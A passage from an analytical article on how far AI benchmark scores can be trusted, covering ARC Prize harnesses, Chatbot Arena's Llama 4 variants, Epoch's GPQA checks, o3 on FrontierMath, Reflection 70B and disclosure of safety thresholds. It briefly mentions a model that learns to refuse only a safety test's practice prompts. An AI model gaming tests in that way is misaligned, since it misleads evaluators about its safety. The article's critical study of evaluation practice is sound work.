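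ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists methods but omits their self-reported scores, which ARC Prize calls "untrustworthy by design". ARC Prize collects these scores but has no reliable way to check them.

### One method kept its score and another lost half

In 2024, ARC Prize tested five systems on both the public set and its newly created semi-private set, and published the results in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*.

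| System | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's method, using GPT-4o | 42% | 43% |
| icecuber, a past competition winner | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5, with minimal prompting | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, with minimal prompting | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5, with minimal prompting | 8% | 4.5% |

Icecuber and Greenblatt's method score almost the same on the public tasks, but Greenblatt's method solves two and a half times as many of the semi-private tasks. If both ran on the full sets of 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks, icecuber's 22-point drop is nearly five standard errors, so chance can't explain it. A developer who published only icecuber's public score of 39% would have badly overstated how well it handles new puzzles.

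ARC Prize suggests that the fall could have come from small samples, contamination, methods that fit the public examples too closely, or easier public tasks, so it doesn't prove that anyone cheated. Contamination through a language model's training data can't explain icecuber's result, because icecuber dates from 2020 and searches through combinations of hand-written image operations. Its author may have chosen operations that suited the public tasks. Easier public tasks probably contributed too, since all three plain language models also lost between a third and a half of their scores.

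Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write and refine many Python programs for each puzzle, then submitted the most promising. The steady score is good evidence that the method works on tasks that neither Greenblatt nor GPT-4o had seen, but weaker evidence that the public score was exactly right. The one-point rise has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the real change could be a drop as large as Claude 3.5's.

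Under today's rules for ARC-AGI-1, icecuber's result would fail the ten-point check and Greenblatt's would pass. The check is much less useful for low scores. On ARC-AGI-3, where the limit is 15 points, a method could score 14% on public games and zero on hidden ones and still pass.

### When the official settings hold a model back

Fixed settings make a comparison fair only if they suit all the models equally. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a local run with two changes. One let the model keep its reasoning between moves, which the official harness discarded after each action. The other, compaction, summarised old material when the conversation grew too long, instead of removing that material. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels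 with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model on the official board had got past the first.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's local score of 38.3% with its official 7.8% and with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These scores probably come from two different sets of tasks. OpenAI's title refers to a tripling, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%. It is about three times 13.3%, the score Zeng, Wang and colleagues give for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. If OpenAI used the public games, its result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5, whose verified score comes from hidden games. It would still show that the official harness greatly understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do.

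François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, largely accepted OpenAI's point. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer could use. He conceded that different settings for different companies might be unfair, but said they were acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

By September ARC Prize was using two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep, and the "provider adapter" uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and shortening long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports three official scores for the model: 62.7% with the standard harness, 38.6% with that harness at medium reasoning effort, and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

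The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% on the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. ARC Prize's main results table puts GPT-6.2 Astra first, with 100% to Claude Fable 5.2's 97.72%. A card that quotes an "official ARC-AGI-3 score" has to name the harness and the reasoning level. If the score is used to support a claim that a model lacks some ability, the lower figure could be seriously misleading.

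Official settings also change over time. While testing Claude Opus 4.8, ARC Prize rewrote its standard prompt to invite the model to carry information forward. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organization would not retest six earlier models because doing so would cost about $40,000. The leaderboard then included scores from before and after the change.

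ARC Prize has applied its cost limit just as inconsistently. Its policy allows at most $10,000 for a semi-private run, and its *Leaderboard* carries a note that it shows only systems below that limit. The Opus 4.8 test exceeded the limit, and GPT-6 Astra's runs at medium effort and above cost between about $17,000 and $48,000 each. A limit is useful because, as ARC Prize points out, brute-force search could solve the early puzzles with enough computing power. But a limit can also hide a capability, because the leaderboard counts unfinished tasks as wrong and a determined attacker may be willing to spend more than a small non-profit.

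ARC Prize explains some gaps in its results well. Its page *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives ARC-AGI-3 results at only one reasoning level and attributes this to the short time available for testing. Readers can see that the model might have scored better at a higher level.

A developer can prepare for a benchmark even when its tasks are hidden, because the format is public. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 came out, and the model roughly quadrupled the record score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles, although there is no evidence that Anthropic had the actual tasks. On Witness, another researcher's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. We would expect this tie if part of the gain were specific to ARC-AGI-3's format, but Witness may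 also test different skills.

### What "verified" means elsewhere

An ARC Prize badge means that the maintainer ran the test. The "verified" badge for tests run on Hugging Face's own service requires a valid token, which Hugging Face describes as cryptographic proof of an auditable evaluation. The verified badge protects well against invented numbers, but not against contamination if the benchmark's items are public. Its conditions also don't stop a developer from running the test several times and posting the best result.

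Hugging Face has other badges that readers could mistake for approval. "Community" marks a score that someone has proposed for a model's page but the page's owner has not yet accepted. "Source" means only that the entry links to logs or another page. Logs let a reader check for faults such as empty replies, but a link to them does not mean that anyone has checked.

Evaluation Cards gives a checkmark to data sent through an organisation's own account. EvalEval presents this checkmark as a sign that the numbers "come straight from the source". The checkmark shows that nobody misquoted the developer, but the developer may still have used a broken harness or the wrong dataset.

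| Label | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize Verified | ARC Prize ran the test on hidden tasks | The settings may not suit the model, and one run may be unusually good or bad |
| Hugging Face "verified" | The test ran on Hugging Face's system | The model may have memorised the items, or the developer may have chosen the best run |
| Evaluation Cards checkmark | The named organisation supplied the score | The test itself may have been faulty |

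MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the MLPerf benchmarks, which measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. A company can publish an MLPerf result without the consortium's review but must describe it as unverified. AILuminate, the consortium's safety benchmark, has a practice test that developers can run themselves and an official test with hidden prompts. This separation matters for refusals because the hidden prompts could expose a model that has learned to refuse only the practice prompts.

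In July 2026 NIST launched a blind-testing programme called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, outside experts can contribute datasets that developers never see, and NIST runs the models on them using the same metrics and scoring for each model. Developers can also submit their own models. The first tests cover models that process images as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video.

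AITE is at an early stage, with few datasets and models. NIST warns that AITE results may not predict performance in other uses and are not a government endorsement. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to take part. AITE cannot yet replace tests of refusal or weapons-related knowledge, although a genomics score could be relevant to a biological risk assessment.

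### Llama 4 and the missing variants

Chatbot Arena, whose operator LMArena now calls itself Arena, works differently from a fixed test. A user enters a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings. On the usual scale for such ratings, the chance that model A beats model B depends on the gap between their ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

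$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes, while a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6%.

In April 2025 Meta released the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick, but its Chatbot Arena score came from a different version. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that the tested model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena added the downloadable version to the Arena, published more than 2,000 of the disputed match-ups and tightened its policy. The original score was official and based on real users' votes, but it did not measure the downloadable model.

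Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) described a more general problem. It analysed two million match-ups involving 243 models from 42 providers and found that a few companies were testing many unreleased variants on Chatbot Arena and could choose which to publish. Meta had tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

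Choosing the best of many variants raises the score because some variants may be better and some may have been lucky with their voters. If 27 variants are equally good, the top one's measured rating will be about two standard errors above its true rating. Luck would also raise the best score on an official refusal test. If a developer submitted 27 variants, each with a 96% chance of refusing any given prompt, to a hidden test of 50 prompts, the chance that at least one would get a perfect score is 98%. If the developer published only that result, the official score would be 100% for a model that fails to refuse 4% of such prompts.

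Arena replied that luck has little effect on its ratings. It estimated that picking the best of 50 variants, each tested with 3,000 votes, adds about 11 points, and objected that a simulated boost of more than 100 points depended on an arbitrary choice of variance. Its estimate is plausible because the best of 50 equal variants is expected to score about 2.25 standard errors too high. A gain of 11 points therefore implies a standard error of roughly five, which is close to what 3,000 votes should give. With 1,000 votes, both the error and the gain would be $\sqrt{3}$ times larger, making the gain about 19 points. In either case, the gain shrinks as new users vote on the released model, whereas a lucky score on a static test stays the same.

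Arena also defended testing unreleased models, saying that its rules for doing so had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could use them. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Arena argued that a benchmark should help developers find their best model and that large gains have to come from real improvements. This defence answers the charge of secret favouritism better than the charge of selective publication. Willison objected that Arena's first response had skipped over the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the winner, which also hides how the developer's other attempts performed.

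Singh and colleagues reported that identical copies of a model received different ratings, and Arena answered that ratings of 1,069 and 1,054 were within each other's margins of error. Arena is right that the difference could be chance, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher rating would still gain 15 points from it.

Arena also criticised a claim that open models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard, and gave the correct share as 40.9%. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to open-weight ones, for a total of 38.6%, so much of the disagreement is about what counts as open.

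Frequent testing also gives a developer more data about which answers score well. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data. Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed items and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the live leaderboard. That objection is fair, but the experiment does show that training on a benchmark's data can greatly improve scores on similar prompts.

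Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had quietly retired 205 of the 243 public models while officially listing only 47 as retired. They asked Arena to publish every score permanently, limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time, and list all retired models.

Arena adopted some of these ideas. It promised to mark retired models. For developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it began labelling scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Since April 2026 it has also required developers to confirm in writing that an early-access model is identical to the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the released model. This rule directly addresses the Llama 4 problem, but Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows a developer to test several variants, receive the results privately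 and withdraw a model during testing. A card that cites an Arena rating should therefore disclose how many variants the developer tried.

### When a local run is better evidence

Many safety questions have no official leaderboard. A developer may need to know whether a model will misuse an internal tool, or whether a new safeguard works in a language that no public benchmark covers. A well-documented local test of that question is more useful than an official score on a loosely related one. A developer can also repeat a local test many times, whereas ARC Prize makes one run.

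Hazardous tests are another case, because maintainers can't safely publish detailed questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, and a developer may be unwilling to give outsiders a model without safeguards. For example, Anthropic had not publicly released Claude Mythos 5, so independent testers could evaluate only Claude Fable 5, the version with safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows how much this mattered on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% with an older model's answers substituted for its refusals and 55.56% without them. Neither score measures the underlying model's knowledge. Only someone with access to Mythos 5 could test that, which mostly meant Anthropic.

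Local runs can also reveal what a standard harness misses, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues went further with Schema, a harness in which models write each ARC-AGI-3 game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. They reported 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, compared with 13.33% under the official harness. They labelled the result as self-reported and unverified, and explained that they reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. The rerun rule raises the result somewhat, and public games can't show how well Schema would do on hidden ones, but 13% was still far below the limit of the model's ability.

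A developer's terms can prevent an official run if they conflict with the benchmark maintainer's rules. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of all users' prompts and replies. ARC Prize requires providers to keep no data, so it declined to run its semi-private tests and said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Both policies are meant to be protective, but the conflict left a leading model without a verified score. ARC Prize later listed Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but it still lists no score for ARC-AGI-3.

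Until those scores appeared, people outside ARC Prize could produce ARC-AGI evidence for Claude Fable 5 only by running the public tasks locally. ARC Prize permits such runs and asks people who publish the results to state which data they used, how they tested, and that ARC Prize has not verified the results.

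## Do self-reported scores agree with independent ones?

Few benchmarks have maintainers who test models as ARC Prize does, so a developer's score is usually checked by someone else running the benchmark locally. Epoch AI compared developers' scores with independent ones on one science test and found close agreement. In a much larger database, scores differed substantially in about half of the cases where several organisations had scored the same thing, but those differences are weak evidence that developers exaggerate.

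### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its own runs. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model it had already tested. The models were released between 2023 and 2025. Seven of the published scores came from the developers' papers, blog posts or documentation. Mistral had published no score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

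| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 |
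| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 |

Epoch divided each difference by its standard error. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction would have been statistically significant, and none went beyond 1. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare, and it found no sign that developers had raised their scores by majority voting.

The significance tests could easily miss a small discrepancy. With standard errors of two to three points, only a gap of about four to six points would have counted as significant. If OpenAI had overstated GPT-5's score by three points, the test would have detected it little more than a quarter of the time. But most of the standard error comes from the choice of questions, and everyone used the same questions, so the raw differences, which are all under three points, are more informative than the tests.

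Self-reported scores are higher than Epoch's in six of seven cases, and by 1.1 points on average across all seven. Developers who reported the best of a few runs would produce a gap of roughly that size. Chance could too, since seven coin tosses split at least as unevenly as six to one in one out of eight tries.

GPQA Diamond is also among the easiest benchmarks to check. Its questions are public, each answer is a letter, and the model needs no tools, so a developer who invented a score could expect someone to notice. Epoch compared only one leading model per developer, and leading models get the most outside attention. Epoch warns that the result may not hold for other benchmarks.

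Agreement also doesn't show that a score is a good measure of ability. If a model had memorised some of the questions, the developer and Epoch would both get the same inflated score. A reliable score on one benchmark doesn't mean the developer's other scores are reliable either. Meta's GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick was within one standard error of Epoch's, but Meta's Chatbot Arena score came from a different version of the model.

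### A database of 102,000 results

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues collected 101,955 reported results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, as of 4 June 2026. They checked who had reported each result, whether the record included the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and whether different reporters agreed. The percentages have very different denominators:

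| Finding | Figure | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| Only one party reported a score | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark |
| At least one basic setting is missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Basic settings present in developers' records | 0.0% | 180 pairs with both a developer's and an outsider's score |
| Basic settings present in outsiders' records | 16.6% | The same 180 pairs |
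| Parties differ by more than the threshold | 7.2% | The 1.8% of pairs with several reporters, about 900 |
| Organisations differ by more than the threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups of scores for the same model, benchmark and metric |

The 98.2% figure means readers can almost never check one party's score against another's within this database. The single reporter is usually an outsider, such as a leaderboard. For example, OpenAI supplied only 27 of the 213 results for GPT-5. Scores reported only by the developer made up 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

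The low safety figure is less reassuring than it looks because it covers only benchmarks in the database, most of which outsiders can run. When a developer tests refusals with its own unpublished prompts, nobody else can repeat the test, and the result may never be added to the database.

The database also misses some independent results. Reuel and colleagues cite FrontierMath as an example where only the developer had reported a GPT-5 score, but Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on it. The true share of pairs with a single reporter is therefore probably somewhat lower than 98.2%.

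The basic settings for an ordinary test are the temperature and the maximum reply length. For an agent test, they also include the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% of the records and the temperature from 93.9%. Even a record with both may not be enough to repeat a test, because the basic settings don't include the prompt or the random seed.

The gap between 0.0% and 16.6% suggests that developers disclose less than outsiders do, but some of it may come from how results enter the database. Many outside results arrive through software that converts the logs of standard harnesses, which can record settings automatically. Developers tend to publish in long documents and blog posts, so a model card could give the temperature and the setting would still count as missing if nobody entered it in the database. Outsiders' records also lacked more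 than four fifths of the settings.

The 7.2% and the 51.9% count the same disagreements in different ways. Among about 900 pairs with several reporters, roughly 65 (7.2%) had at least one metric on which the scores differed by more than the threshold. But several organisations had scored the same metric in only 181 groups, which can belong to at most 181 pairs. The remaining 700 or more pairs could never count as divergent because they had no scores to compare, for example because one party had reported accuracy and another a different metric. The 51.9% (94 of 181 groups) is therefore a better measure of how often scores differ when they can be compared, though it rests on a small and unrepresentative fraction of the database.

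### Why a five-point gap doesn't prove inflation

Reuel and colleagues flag a group of scores if the highest and lowest differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is five points for a percentage. They state that this rule ignores sampling error. Suppose an outsider tested the invented card's model on another 50 of the 400 prompts, and it refused 45 instead of 49. The rule would flag this eight-point gap, but even if the model had not changed, chance would split the six failures between the two samples at least this unevenly about one time in five.

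Gaps can arise by chance even if both parties use the same items, because a model's answers vary between runs. If question difficulty is evenly spread, as in Miller's example, two identical runs of a 100-question test would differ by more than five percentage points about a third of the time, and two identical runs of a 500-question test would do so about 5% of the time.

Differences in settings also cause scores to diverge, as the earlier examples of changed harnesses show. On the Evaluation Cards site of Reuel and colleagues, the rate of divergence between parties was 21% in November 2026. A single party's scores for the same model diverged across settings in 475 of 2,761 groups (17%). The two rates cover different groups of scores, so the comparison is rough, but differences in settings could plausibly explain most of the disagreement between parties.

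By November the site covered 134,652 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, more than two and a half times as many as in June. Of these, 78% lacked at least one item of the set-up, and 92% came from third parties. The fall in divergence from 51.9% to 21% may reflect the many new results or a change in how the site counts, so it doesn't show that reporters now agree more.

Some flagged disagreements may come from comparing scores for different models, metrics or benchmarks. In samples of 200 names each, Reuel and colleagues found that their software had correctly matched 98.3% of models, but only 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. These errors can create a false disagreement by merging two benchmarks with similar names, or hide a real one by splitting one benchmark in two.

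Most importantly, the flag doesn't show which score is higher, and it can apply when neither score comes from the model's developer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and the evaluation organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Neither developed the model, and they may have tested different sizes of it, since Meta released several. Measuring inflation in self-reported scores would require subtracting outsiders' scores from developers' scores under matching settings. Even on this popular benchmark, only 12 of 401 models had scores from both a developer and an outsider.

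The threshold can also be too lenient. If a developer reports a refusal rate of 99% and an independent evaluator finds 95%, the four-point gap would not be flagged, even though the model fails five times as often as the developer reported.

Complaints from users are even weaker evidence. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, found that roughly half of 12 discussions about benchmarks involved trouble reproducing reported scores. People who reproduce a score without difficulty have little reason to start a discussion, so the study doesn't show how often attempts fail.

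### Scores copied from other developers

A developer's table usually includes rival models that the developer may not have tested. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 of them, some or all of the rivals' scores came from other reports. Developers reran every model under one set-up in only eight reports, and eight reports included any third-party evaluation.

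Copying a rival's score can make a comparison misleading even when both numbers are accurate. Suppose a developer measures its own model at 72% and copies a score of 68% from a rival's report. Both scores may be correct for the settings used, but a change in prompting style can easily move a score by more than four points. The reader has two self-reported scores from companies with opposite interests, and no results for the two models under the same conditions.

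Sometimes a developer has to copy a rival's scores because it can't run the rival's model. Türkoğlu asks only that developers mark which scores they copied. Rerunning the rival models is better, but a developer may spend weeks finding the best prompts for its own model and test the others with default settings. The report on the open-weight model Mistral 7B says its developers reran all the benchmarks with their own pipeline, and it also mentions an independent human evaluation. Türkoğlu counts that mention as third-party evidence, which is a fairly low standard for the eight reports.

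Türkoğlu drew the 40 reports at random from 64 eligible ones, taking a set number from each period. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded every report and supplied a quotation for each value. A script checked that the quotations existed, and a third model settled disagreements. No human has yet checked the coding, though the two models agreed well on these items. The sample left out models without a linked paper, which are the least documented, so practice across all open-weight models may be worse.

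### o3 on FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented o3 and announced a score of just over 25% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Nobody outside OpenAI could check the result, because the model was not yet public. OpenAI's announcement contained two figures for o3, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, and it was unclear why they differed.

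People had another reason for doubt once OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became known. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch was still finalising a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and admitted that it should have communicated more clearly. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score but could not vouch for it before an independent test.

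That test came four months later, when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. On 18 April, Epoch published a score of about 10%. Crouse reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that the model came only third in Epoch's results, behind OpenAI's o3-mini.

The difference in problem sets, which Epoch suggested as one cause of the gap, can't explain all of it if the later set of 290 problems kept all 180 of the earlier ones. A model that scores 25% on 180 problems has solved 45 of them. If it solved the same 45 and failed every new problem, it would still score 15.5% on the set of 290.

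The model had changed as well. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested o3 before its release. *Nobody's Perfect* quotes the foundation as saying that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computation than the one it had tested. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, reports a similar explanation from OpenAI, that the December score had relied on aggressive computation settings and that OpenAI had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use.

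More computation can make a difference of this size. In Epoch's later experiment, GPT-5 solved 29% of FrontierMath problems in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. The higher figure shows how much ability a single run can miss, although a user could not obtain that score without the answer key to pick out the successes.

OpenAI's 25% was probably a true result for a system that nobody else could use. Epoch AI's 10% was a better guide to what customers were getting, but it greatly understated how far the technology had advanced by December 2024. Neither score is a clean measure of mathematical ability, because the benchmark contained faulty problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed.

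OpenAI also reported a higher FrontierMath score for o3-mini (32%) than Epoch measured (11%). *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch as saying, "We lack full insight into their methods." OpenAI would have prevented most of the speculation by including a line in its announcement about the harness, the number of attempts and the problem set.

By 2026 the procedure had improved, and readers no longer had to wait months for an independent score. Epoch AI got access to GPT-5.4 before its release and ran the tests itself. The Pro version scored 50% on the lower tiers of FrontierMath and 38% on the hardest.

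### Reflection 70B

The Reflection case had a different cause. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with further training. He called it the world's best open-source model and published very high benchmark scores for it.

Outsiders could download Reflection 70B, and they challenged its self-reported scores within two days. OODA Loop's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B’s performance questioned, accused of fraud* quotes a finding by Artificial Analysis that the model did no better on MMLU than the older Llama 3 70B and significantly worse than Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was supposed to improve on. Shumer replied that the uploaded files were a mixture of several models and that the version on the company's own servers performed better. According to The Decoder (2024), he then gave selected people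 access to a private version, and Artificial Analysis repeated its test. A good result on that version could not have verified the self-reported scores, because the testers could not confirm which model they were testing.

A month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an account of what had gone wrong, along with the model, the data and the evaluation code. He had found that a bug in how the code handled replies from an outside service had raised the scores on two mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives the old and new scores.

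| Benchmark | Announced | Rerun | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |

Chaudhary said all but two of the original scores had held up. Yuchen Jin, who had helped host the model, objected that at least four had changed. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop in its score amounts to about three problems and could easily be chance. The drop on MATH is far too large to be chance. On GSM8K the error rate rose sixfold, from 0.8% to 4.8%, but the change looks small in a table that shows only the percentage correct.

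The new scores were self-reported too. VentureBeat describes the original scores as "alleged third-party benchmarking test results", but Shumer later referred to them as benchmarks that Chaudhary had reported. Chaudhary's company had supplied the training data, and Shumer had invested in the company. A test run by an outsider is therefore not independent if the outsider has a stake in the model.

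Some critics suspected that the online version had passed questions on to Anthropic's Claude, because its replies sometimes referred to Claude. Chaudhary reproduced some of this behaviour but denied using Claude. Others pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that would fit the explanation. Outsiders could use the published files to check the new scores, but not to establish what had been running in September. Shumer conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported" (The Decoder, *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance*, 2024).

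The main problem with o3 was that OpenAI had measured one system and released another. Faulty code was at least part of the problem with Reflection 70B, and a rushed launch, in which nobody checked that the public files worked, made it worse. Neither case proves that a developer made up a number.

### What developers stand to gain

Even an honest developer has reasons to prefer a high score. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) describes how benchmarks have changed from shared research tools into tools for ranking, publicity and deployment decisions. A record score brings attention and investment. Türkoğlu conjectures, without measuring it, that careful tests also take computing power away from the model itself, and that a claim looks weaker when its developer admits that it is untested.

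These incentives can distort results without any dishonesty, because people look harder for mistakes in a result they dislike. A developer whose model does unexpectedly badly on a mathematics test checks for cut-off replies and broken scoring, but may just publish a score of 99.2%. Over many tests, this habit removes the errors that lower scores and keeps those that raise them.

Developers have the opposite incentive on tests of dangerous capability, because a low score may let them release the model with fewer safeguards. A fault that makes the model fail is therefore more likely to go uncorrected. Epoch's comparison and the Reflection case concern scores that might be too high, so they provide no evidence on whether developers' scores for dangerous capabilities are too low. The o3 case suggests that a weak set-up can greatly understate what a model can do, since Epoch, with less computation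 and perhaps a weaker harness, recorded less than half the score that OpenAI had reached. An outsider who repeats a developer's test with the same weak set-up could get the same score, and both would underestimate the model.

Developers also want high scores on refusal tests, but none of these comparisons pairs a developer's refusal rate with an outsider's for the same model. Readers therefore have to judge such scores by how easily someone else could check them. Outsiders challenged Reflection's scores within two days because anyone could download the model, while Epoch had to wait four months to test o3. If a developer doesn't publish its refusal test, outsiders may never challenge the score.

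The label "self-reported" means that a score's publisher had an interest in it, but it doesn't justify subtracting a fixed number of points. Epoch's results suggest that on a public multiple-choice test of a widely available model, the developer's score is probably within a few points of what an outsider would get. If the test involves tools, many attempts or a private harness, the score may come from a set-up that readers can't use, and an outsider's result could be less than half as high.

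The invented card's 98% is easier to trust because its 400 prompts are public. Anyone with access to the model could run them all and publish the result, so the developer has a reason to find its own mistakes first. That reason would be much weaker if the prompts were secret.

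## What more must be disclosed when a safety conclusion rests on the score?

Even if outsiders confirm the invented card's refusal rate, the rate alone doesn't show whether the model is safe enough to release. A safety conclusion depends on whether one model's score meets a fixed threshold, so facts that hardly affect a leaderboard ranking can determine whether the conclusion is sound.

### When 54% is not below 60%

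A rule-out threshold is a score below which a developer concludes that a dangerous capability is absent. McCaslin and colleagues distinguish it from a rule-in threshold, above which the developer concludes that the capability is present. A test may support only one of the two. In their hypothetical example, science and engineering undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, and answering the questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score below 60% is therefore strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill, but a higher score is only minor evidence that it has the skill, and the developer would need to test further.

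Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model gets 26 of 48 questions right, or 54%. This score doesn't rule out the capability, because the 95% Wilson interval runs from 40% to 67% and the model's true rate could well be above the threshold. A model with a true rate of 65% would score below 60% on a test of this length about one time in five. To bring the whole interval below 60%, the model would have to get no more than 22 of the 48 questions right (46%), or score the same 54% on a test of about 270 questions.

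It also matters when the developer chose the threshold. A developer who has seen a score of 54% can set the threshold at 60%, but might have set it at 70% after seeing 62%. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to state whether they set the threshold before or after the run. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three 2025 reports they examined, for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, specified what results would have changed its conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but didn't explain what combination of results would have led to a higher risk rating.

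Developers can reasonably object to binding thresholds, because tests vary in quality and a rigid threshold on one flawed test could force a bad decision. Reed and colleagues accept this, and suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk. Developers could still revise the set as they learn more.

Without such a set, it is hard to say when a gradual rise has gone too far. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, graders estimated that the work teams did with Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz doubted that this method would identify the model that crosses the next threshold.

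### The tested model and the released model

Developers often run safety tests on a snapshot, a version of the model saved before release. The released model may have the same name but perform very differently.

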